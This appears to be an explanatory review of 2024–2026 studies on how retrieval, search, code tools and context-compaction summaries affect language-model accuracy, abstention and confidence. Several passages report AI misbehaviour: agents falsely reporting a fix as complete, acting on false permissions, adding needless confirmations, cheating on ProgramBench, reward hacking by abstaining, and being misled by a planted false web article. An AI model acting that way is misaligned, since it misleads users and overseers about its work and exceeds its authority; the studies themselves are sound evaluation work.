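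The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, therefore errs in opposite directions depending on the prompt. It filled nearly every gap when the prompt didn't mention gaps, and withheld answers it knew when the prompt forbade it to use them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also found that models given only irrelevant documents refuse questions they could have answered. Which error is worse depends on the subject. Visa rules change often, so an answer from memory may be out of date and harmful. For well-known facts, forbidding answers from memory mostly blocks correct ones.

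The strict instruction also gives little protection against a passage that contains a wrong answer, because the passage seems to answer the question. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the context lacked the information. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one of the five passages had a false name or number in place of the right one. In the second case, 63% of their answers repeated the false detail. Checking each answer against the model's answer without passages reduced the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers.

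### Newer models

The largest recent test reverses the 2024 finding. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The retriever searched a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which contained the answers to 700 of the questions. Another 300 questions concerned things that the wiki documented only later. The models could use their memory as well as the passages.

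One unanswerable question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered that copper was not on the list and that the context did not contain the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. The right answer is 4. The researchers count Qwen's answer as a failure, because a page missing from an old copy of a wiki can't show that the item doesn't exist. They add that such denials are especially risky when the reader is an AI agent, because a person who asks about a new item probably knows that it exists.

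The table gives averages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, in per cent:

| | Admitted not knowing (unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| One round of retrieval | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| Up to three rounds | 46.4 | 69.3 |

One round of retrieval made models abstain more often, significantly so in 38 of the 40 combinations. The older figures conflict with this less directly than they seem to, because Claude and Gemini abstained on most or all of the FreshQA questions before they had any passages, so their rates could hardly rise. The models in the Minecraft test rarely abstained without passages, and a list that lacks copper armour may have made the missing information easier to detect.

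Further rounds of searching undid part of the gain. If the model judged the passages from its first search inadequate, it could request up to two more searches. On average, this added about six right answers on the 700 answerable questions and removed about 30 correct admissions that the model lacked the answer on the 300 unanswerable ones. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at first said that it lacked information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes, which is a negative flip because declining was the right response. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the model's own follow-up searches.

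Part of the difficulty seems to be that people write about what exists and what they know, and seldom record that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the questions were unanswerable. In that study, web search produced the best accuracy on answerable questions but a lower rate of correct abstention than a poorer collection of documents did.

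This is a concern for systems that search repeatedly. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a product that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. Its example is a question about the server used in a project, where one database holds the server's ID and another holds its specifications. Repeated search is the right method there because the answer exists, but when there is no answer, each new round is another chance to retrieve a passage that only looks like one.

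Larger models were more accurate on the Minecraft questions, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model reported that information was missing. The test works best on models whose training ended before the new pages appeared, and 20 of the 27 models tested were open-weight, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

Training a model to decline has not removed the trade-off either. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", and both models then abstained less. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model whose developers had trained it more specifically to decline. It declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions whose answers were in the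 wiki.

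## Web search, code execution and stated confidence

A model that answers when it should decline can still warn its user by stating low confidence. Xuan and colleagues concluded that how tools affect this stated confidence depends on the kind of tool. Evidence tools, such as web search, bring in outside information that may be incomplete or wrong. Verification tools, such as a Python interpreter, run what the model has written and return a definite result. In their experiments, search made a model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident.

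### Confidence in wrong answers

The comparison uses one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings. In direct prompting, the model answered without tools. In prompted tool use, it received instructions for calling a tool. In trained tool use, the researchers first trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

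The model stated its confidence in each answer, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated:

mean confidence on wrong answers = (total confidence stated on wrong answers) ÷ (number of wrong answers)

They counted only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so that each figure covers the same questions. The table gives accuracy on all questions, followed by mean confidence on those shared wrong answers:

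| | Direct prompting | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

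Natural Questions and HotpotQA consist of factual questions, and the other three sets consist of competition mathematics problems. The changes in confidence between direct prompting and trained tool use are statistically significant.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. An interpreter returns an error message when a program crashes, which gives the model a reason for doubt. A search engine gives no such signal because it nearly always returns results, even when they don't answer the question. The model may then treat having searched as support for its answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

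### What the measure leaves out

Comparing the same questions isolates the change in confidence but excludes negative flips, which are questions the model answered correctly without search and incorrectly with it. The rise in confidence from 0.879 to 0.948 therefore shows only that search made the model more confident in errors it already made without search.

On MATH-500, the model solved 317 of the 500 problems by direct prompting and 243 with prompted code use, so there were at least 74 negative flips. None counts towards the confidence figure, which fell from 0.971 to 0.913. By that measure the model became less overconfident, even though it solved nearly a quarter fewer problems. The study does not report the model's confidence on the negative flips.

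The effect of the tool is also hard to separate from the effect of the subject, because the researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. Without tools, the model's confidence in its wrong mathematical answers was already about 0.97, so it had little room to rise. With code execution, it fell to between 0.87 and 0.89, but someone who reviewed only answers below 70% confidence would probably still miss most of those errors.

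The two kinds of tool look more alike on a broader measure, expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Calibration error was 0.699 for the trained search agent on HotpotQA and 0.692 for the trained code agent on AIME 2024, where both were usually wrong. It was 0.151 for the code agent on MATH-500, where the agent was usually right.

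Search quality matters in the same way. On SimpleQA-verified, another set of factual questions, the trained search agent answered 34.8% correctly when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% correctly with live web search. Its calibration error was 0.610 with the Wikipedia copy and about 0.2 with live search. A model that almost always states high confidence looks badly calibrated on hard questions and fairly well calibrated on easy ones, whichever tool it uses.

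### Code in place of an argument

Running a program shows what it computes, but not whether the result answers the question. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied what happens when models neglect this distinction. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter.

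Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the gains were uneven. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 19.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5. No other model gained more than 4.4 points, and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3.

The researchers also found that the reasoning behind correct answers was often worse with the interpreter. They call this Tool-Induced Myopia, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In one problem, the model had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra, then wrote a script that tried every pairing for each starting number up to a limit. The script found three sets. The model concluded that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as its answer. The answer is right,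 but the search can't rule out a fourth set beyond the limit.

GPT-5, acting as the judge, preferred the solution written without tools in 52.4% of comparisons on average. The gap was widest for GPT-4.1-mini's solutions, at 58.6% to 41.4%. Solutions written with the interpreter contained fewer arithmetic mistakes but more unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies. They also left out slightly more of the reference solution's steps, 48.8% compared with 46.2%.

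These differences are modest, and the two models that gained the most accuracy are exceptions. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter 58.6% of the time, and o4-mini's 50.9% of the time. The gap in favour of tool-free solutions generally widened as models made more tool calls. The calls may not be the cause, because harder problems probably need more of them.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues judged reasoning only where the final answer was correct, so the flaws they describe are not confident errors in the sense of wrong answers. They also did not measure confidence, so their results don't contradict the fall in confidence that Xuan and colleagues found. But their results do limit the claim that code execution grounds a model. A model gets an error message when its program crashes, but not when the program runs smoothly and tests too few cases. Because a capable model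 writes fewer programs that crash, it may receive fewer of the warnings that are supposed to limit its confidence.

Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished code changes and found that Claude Opus 4.5 was also overconfident, predicting a 61% success rate when the true rate was 27%. Across the models, agents were 5.5 times as likely to confidently predict success for a failed change as to doubt a successful one. The study shows that working with code does not prevent overconfidence, but the reviewing agents could not see the test results, so it leaves open what effect running the tests would have had.

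To make GPT-4.1 rely less on the interpreter, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues instructed it to treat code results "only as helpful hints". The judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse solutions worked better. The judge preferred the fine-tuned model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

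### The tool-use tax

Prompting Qwen2.5-3B to use code made it worse at mathematics, though later training made it better. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of loss more closely. They gave three models school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, each in its original form and in four versions with added sentences, such as irrelevant background or paraphrases. The models either reasoned in writing or used a calculator. The models also answered HotpotQA questions from supplied text, with or without tools for searching and reading it.

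All three models did worse on arithmetic with the calculator. The added sentences were not the main reason, because the gap was just as clear on the original problems. On those, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% without the calculator and 51.2% with it.

The study records how many of the failures with tools were also failures without them. Combined with the accuracy figures, this gives the number of flips in each direction:

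| | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 951 | 117 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 460 | 69 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 408 | 55 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 112 | 68 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 81 | 61 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 90 | 79 | −0.6 |

The GSM8K rows cover 2,500 problems and the HotpotQA rows 1,785 questions, counting each version separately. GPT-4.1-mini's result on HotpotQA looks like no change if only average accuracy is reported, but the tools turned 90 right answers into wrong ones. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, and the five versions of a question are not independent.

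Zhang and colleagues added the parts of tool use one at a time to find where accuracy was lost. Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% of the arithmetic problems by ordinary written reasoning, and 84.8% when its prompt followed the tool-calling format but offered no tools. Accuracy dropped to 30.6% when it could call a calculator that returned nothing useful, and was 52.1% with a working calculator. The researchers call the loss from the format and the calling procedure the "tool-use tax", and argue that real calculation helped too little to make up for it. Of the problems that models missed with the useless calculator but solved with the working one, they could already solve about 90–95% without tools.

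The tax results partly from the prompts. The prompt without tools instructed the model to reason step by step before answering. The calculator prompt instructed it not to calculate in its head and to explain briefly after answering. A model that follows these instructions and receives useless output is bound to fail, so the drop to 30.6% exaggerates the harm from calling a tool. The models also seem to have stopped too soon. They averaged between 1.05 and 1.45 calls per problem, and the most common failure was making too few calculations to reach the answer.

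Even so, a bad calculator can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. In one condition, the calculator ignored the model's expression and returned the correct final answer, yet GPT-4.1-mini answered only 82.2% of the problems correctly, compared with 90.7% without any tool.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with a small classifier that decides whether the model should make another call when it is about to answer. With an added instruction to reflect first, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 50.6% to 74.9%. The larger Qwen model gained about four points and GPT-4.1-mini less than one, and all three models still did better with no calculator.

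The study did not measure the models' stated confidence. How much tool use hurts accuracy depends on training. Trained tool use raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 77.0%, and o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 improved a lot with their own providers' code interpreters.

### Search with larger models

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) extends the evidence on search beyond small models by testing GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each developer on 783 factual questions that they could in principle answer from memory. Web search raised every model's accuracy, for example from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5 and from 41.4% to 74.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kale reports that calibration worsened and confidence became inflated when search was available. GPT-5's average overconfidence with search can't be large, because with 90.7% accuracy it can be at most 9.3 points. A few wrong answers given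 with very high confidence would still be a problem if users stopped checking.

Other results are mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped forecasting agents on questions about economics and sports, but often made no difference or did harm on politics and on science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. So search does not always inflate confidence, and its effect probably depends on the subject and the quality of the results.

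A single false page in the search results can matter a great deal. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds with 15,476 linked articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions about them. Because the people, laws and events were invented, a model had to search for the answers. They ran each question with ordinary search results, then with one false article placed at the top of the first results. The true articles remained available, and the model could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

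GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when its search results included the false article, a relative drop of 72%. OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. The agents' stated confidence stayed high, and they hardly searched more. GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. Four reliable articles gave it as $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist, and called the true figure a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read that article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including reliable ones, and still gave the false figure. In those runs, the agent had already found the evidence but weighed it wrongly, so more searching would not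 have helped.

The prompt had told the agents to be sceptical and to compare sources. People could do this with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The sample is small, but it shows that the questions were answerable.

Shah and Ozgur wrote the false article to deceive, with a fabricated study and an attack on the correct figure that would seldom accompany an honest mistake on a web page. The experiment also compares good search results with bad ones, rather than search with no search. Despite these limits, it provides a large number of answers that went from right to wrong while the models remained confident, which the Qwen2.5-3B experiment lacks.

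### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues also tried to train overconfidence away. Ordinary reinforcement learning for search agents rewards a right answer and ignores the stated confidence, so an agent loses nothing by claiming to be certain. One remedy subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

reward = correct − λ × (confidence − correct)²

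Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states 20% confidence.

With λ = 1, however, the model has little reason to attempt hard questions. At a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.04 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. With λ = 1/3, the honest attempt earns about 0.15. The researchers' own design, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward, uses different formulas for right and wrong answers:

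reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − confidence)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ × confidence²

A right answer always gets a reward of at least 1, and a wrong one never gets more than 0. β₁ and β₂ control how much confidence matters. They need to be equal, because otherwise the model gets the highest reward by overstating or understating its confidence. If both equal β, the new reward is the Brier version with λ = β ÷ (1 + β), multiplied by a constant, so the important change is the greater weight on being right.

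The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error for Qwen2.5-3B after training with each reward:

| Reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.1%, 0.528 | 27.4%, 0.699 | 34.8%, 0.610 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 24.3%, 0.148 | 21.2%, 0.027 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5%, 0.307 | 28.5%, 0.329 | 35.8%, 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5%, 0.303 | 29.2%, 0.286 | 36.6%, 0.192 |

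The margin-separated reward cut the error by roughly half or more on two of the three sets without reducing accuracy, and the improvement carried over to SimpleQA-verified, which was not used in training. Two other models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, also became better calibrated. But an error of 0.303 still means confidence and accuracy differ by about 30 percentage points on average.

Xuan and colleagues treat the low accuracy with λ = 1 as reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to score well without doing the task properly. On Natural Questions, the published scores are almost exactly what a model would get if it stated 100% confidence on about 31% of the questions, got 71% of those right, and stated 0% on all the others. It had in effect learned to abstain. About 9% of its answers were confident errors, whereas after ordinary training the model got 57% of the questions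 wrong, mostly with high confidence. However, training with λ = 1 also produced only about half as many right answers as ordinary training.

The margin-separated reward also helped the code agent, but it helped least where the agent was usually wrong. Calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024. None of these rewards compares an answer with what the model would have said without the tool, so they penalize an error introduced by the tool no more than one the model would have made anyway.

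## Summaries of an agent's own work and notes about a codebase

On a long task, an agent relies on text that a model has written about the agent's earlier work, as well as on text from outside sources such as linters, search engines and calculators.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's history includes the user's instructions, the model's reasoning and every tool result, so it grows with each step and eventually approaches that limit. Most agent software then uses compaction, which replaces most of the history with a model-written summary that the agent continues from. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this automatically. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex then warns users that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

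Compaction prompts usually call for more than a record of events. Codex's prompt, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), calls for "key decisions" and "clear next steps" as well as progress and constraints. The agent sees the summary below a note explaining that another model started the task and advising the agent to build on that work without duplicating it. This advice is sensible if the summary is right, but it gives the agent little reason to recheck anything.

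### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose a user reports that a program loses some rows when it imports a spreadsheet. This trace is invented:

1. The agent reads the error log and writes, "The bug is probably in the parser. I haven't looked at the date converter yet."
2. The history reaches the limit. The first summary lists a next step: "Fix the parser bug that drops rows."
3. The agent rewrites part of the parser and runs the existing tests, which pass. None of them uses the user's spreadsheet.
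4. The second summary reads, "Cause: parser dropped rows. Fixed, tests pass. Remaining: write the release note."
5. The agent writes the release note and reports that it has solved the problem. The fault was in the date converter, and the program still loses rows.

The first summary left out the word "probably" and the unchecked alternative, and the second took a finished edit to mean the repair was complete. Neither contains a wild invention, but once the original line is gone, the agent cannot see that the parser was a guess, so it acts without any sign of doubt.

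### Tracing entries to their sources

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Eighteen ask for the decisions made, 17 ask for the remaining work, and 21 ask for at least one of these.

They then examined summaries written with the prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. The agent worked on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and attempted each task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and summariser. Min and Chen call an entry supported if a tool output or the previous summary establishes its content. A judge model, Jev, estimated the probability that each entry had such a source, and they counted anything below 0.5 as unsupported:

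| Section of the summary | Share unsupported | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pending user requests | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open TODOs | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
| Whole summary | 17.9% | 26,881 |

Unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones in a sample of about 300 decisions and TODOs (90.6% versus 92.2%). Plans seldom have a source because tools return data rather than plans. The user's instruction doesn't count as a source, so an entry that accurately restates the task is still marked unsupported. OpenClaw puts the task at the top of the pending requests in every summary, which could account for nearly half of that section. The judge also tends to miss real sources, so the percentages of unsupported entries are upper limits.

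The measure is also too lenient in one respect, because it counts the previous summary as a source. A guess that enters one summary therefore counts as supported when the next summary repeats it. The parser claim in the invented trace, for example, would count as unsupported the first time and supported the second. This rule probably explains part of the fall in the unsupported share, from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% in third and later ones.

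Only 20.5% of unsupported decisions and TODOs reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary contained about four, so the summariser kept producing new ones. The 20.5% may be too low, since Min and Chen matched entries by nearly identical wording and would have missed a guess that was later reworded as a fact.

### The failed runs

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine because the task's reference solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and three others contradicted a tool output.

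In 15 runs, the most common pattern, the summary changed the meaning of the task when restating it. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary included a TODO to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In five runs, the summary added something to deliver. One task required only a refund, but the summary included an instruction to report the resulting transaction, so the agent submitted the transaction number as an answer and failed.

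The figure of 29 out of 35 is less striking than it looks. Min and Chen traced only the failed runs, but successful runs presumably follow the summary's entries too, since the summary is the agent's main guide after compaction. An agent with its full history might also have misread the request about the movies. The 35 runs come from only ten task templates, and one template accounts for nine of the runs.

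Their pruning experiment is better evidence that the entries do harm. After each compaction, software deleted every entry that Jev scored below 0.5 and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs, on AppWorld's test tasks and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks:

| | Full history | Summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
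| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Pruning helped in every row, although the last gain was only two tasks out of 95. Average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in the first three rows and fell by one point in the last.

Deleting entries helps even though about nine in ten of them are correct, probably because the user's instruction stayed in the agent's context after compaction. The agent therefore lost nothing when an accurate restatement was deleted, and could no longer be misled by an inaccurate one. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line in two runs out of three. With that entry pruned, the agent went back to the instruction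 and correctly changed the habit to "no" every time.

Pruning can also remove useful notes. In one case it deleted a note that limited a text message to newly registered people, and MiniMax-M3 then failed that task in two of three runs. The choice of judge also matters, because results fell below those of the unpruned summary in three of the four settings when the summarising model judged its own entries.

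### Permissions that nobody gave

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested individual sentences more directly. Each simulated task came with a ledger listing which actions the agent could take and which needed approval. Chu looked for summary sentences that contradicted the ledger, replaced them with neutral filler, and reran the agent from the same point.

Such sentences were rare in summaries by the two small open-weight models that Chu tested on new tasks. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. The false permissions mattered more. In one case, an approver had agreed to a renaming and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded the approval as conditional. The agent went ahead with the renaming in two of the four runs that included that sentence and in none without it. Across two sets of reruns,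 replacing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu decided to pool those sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

Invented restrictions had no significant effect in the test that Chu had planned in advance. Agents asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original sentences and in 119 without them. Many of these restrictions followed a request that the system had already rejected, and agents may have found other reasons in the summary to ask.

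Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agent's prompt with one explaining where approval requirements come from. This reduced the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

### Benchmarks that barely register the loss

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) mostly found that frequent compaction didn't lower agents' scores, as would be expected if summaries often misled them. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three benchmarks with long tasks. In PaperBench, agents reproduce machine-learning research; in ProgramBench, they rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read; and in PostTrainBench, they train a small language model.

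The researchers varied how much history an agent could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens (short pieces of text). GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. Its scores and those of Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Gemini's scores were also steady, but it seldom accumulated enough text to compact, so they provide little evidence about how compaction affects it.

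The experiment covered only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs for each setting. It compared frequent compaction with occasional compaction but had no runs without compaction, so it could miss a loss that happens at the first summary.

In the same runs, summaries lost the task's rules. ProgramBench forbids agents to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything that isn't their own implementation. Although the compaction prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Salle and colleagues can't say whether the omissions led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

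In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of the constraints that users had stated. They lost only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), only about 17% of side constraints survived. That study tested mostly open-weight models on histories cut off at 100,000 tokens.

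### Where the information is stored

The two October studies conflict less than their titles suggest. An agent rebuilding a program can reread its files on disk if the summary is poor, but much of what an AppWorld agent learns exists only in its history. AppWorld also fails a task outright if the agent sends a friend too many movie titles, whereas PaperBench and ProgramBench give partial credit, and their main scores don't measure whether the agent remembered how it was supposed to work. Min and Chen also forced compaction at 4,096 tokens or fewer, so their agents had to rely on a summary after seeing very little.

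Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, provide evidence that how an agent's history is stored affects whether it succeeds. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped a successful run partway, and had one of 12 models summarise the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish the task from the summary, using no more actions than the original run took after that point. It succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Since the agent had solved every task reliably, most of the failures are probably negative flips, though the tight limit on actions must have caused some.

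Later compaction made web research harder and coding easier:

| Share of the run completed | Research, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In the last column, the agent had only the task and the partly edited code, with no history or summary. It still finished most tasks, and early in the run it did about as well as it did with a summary. A research agent has no equivalent of the partly edited code to record what it has found.

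The failures took two main forms. When a summary left out findings or progress, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent was more likely to stop early, as in the invented parser case. Only early stopping looks like a confident error, because repeating work wastes time but doesn't give the user a wrong answer.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

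A summariser has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with its full history while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

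In one example, a coding task required removing calls to a function from one file and keeping them in another. The instruction in the summary was to remove the function "from everywhere". The agent did so, and the tests failed. If the agent had continued with its full history, its next step would have been to leave the second file alone and start testing, which would have exposed the error.

Slipstream raised success over ordinary compaction by 2.6 to 8.8 points on coding tasks and 1.3 to 4.6 points on web research in tests with two open-weight models. Running the two processes in parallel without the judge produced no clear gain, so the improvement comes from the judge's check. The judge rejected at most 8.5% of summaries.

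About 90% of the compaction failures in that study were omissions, while Min and Chen mostly blamed unsupported entries. Labeling may explain part of this difference. The movie TODO left out a condition, so one researcher could call it an omission and another a rewritten constraint. But Slipstream can restore missing information, which deleting entries can't do.

Slipstream has a different weakness because it judges a summary against the agent's own next steps. If the agent already believes the bug is in the parser, it will probably edit the parser next, and the judge will accept a summary that says to do so. Min and Chen's test could catch that entry in the first summary, because no tool output showed where the bug was.

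Developers can also train models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that wrote the summaries moved a coding agent's success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, used the same idea as Slipstream during training. They measured how much a summary changes the agent's behaviour:

distortion = sum, over the tokens of the agent's later actions, of KL(probabilities given the summary ‖ probabilities given the full history)

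KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Adding a penalty for distortion to the reward for completing tasks raised a small model's accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on web research and from 46.8% to 51.1% on coding. The full-history agent is again the standard, so only the reward for completing tasks discourages mistakes that this agent would also have made.

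### Notes about a codebase

Many software projects now include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which gives coding agents an overview of the code and instructions for building and testing it. Unlike a compaction summary, it stays the same from one task to the next. Developers write it themselves or have an agent generate it.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files such as AGENTS.md with four combinations of agent and model, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Model-written files lowered the success rate by about 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Developer-written files, which only the second set had, raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. The model-written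 files raised costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

The files did affect what the agents did. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the cost. The overviews didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, even spent steps searching for and rereading a file already in its context.

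In a smaller study, Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the agent received such notes. These are the numbers of successful runs:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Separate notes to read when needed | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

The differences are well within what chance could produce, but the study has only 17 tasks. Khatri estimates that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The larger study is therefore stronger evidence that the files make little difference.

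Khatri's inspection of near misses suggests why. The agents usually failed because they designed or wired up a feature incorrectly, not because they lacked a fact about the project. Khatri reran two of these tasks, and the notes did not turn either into a success. Claude Code solved one of them in two of three runs without notes, one of three with the file, and none of three with the separate notes. That would be a negative flip if it held up in more runs, but three per condition are too few to tell.

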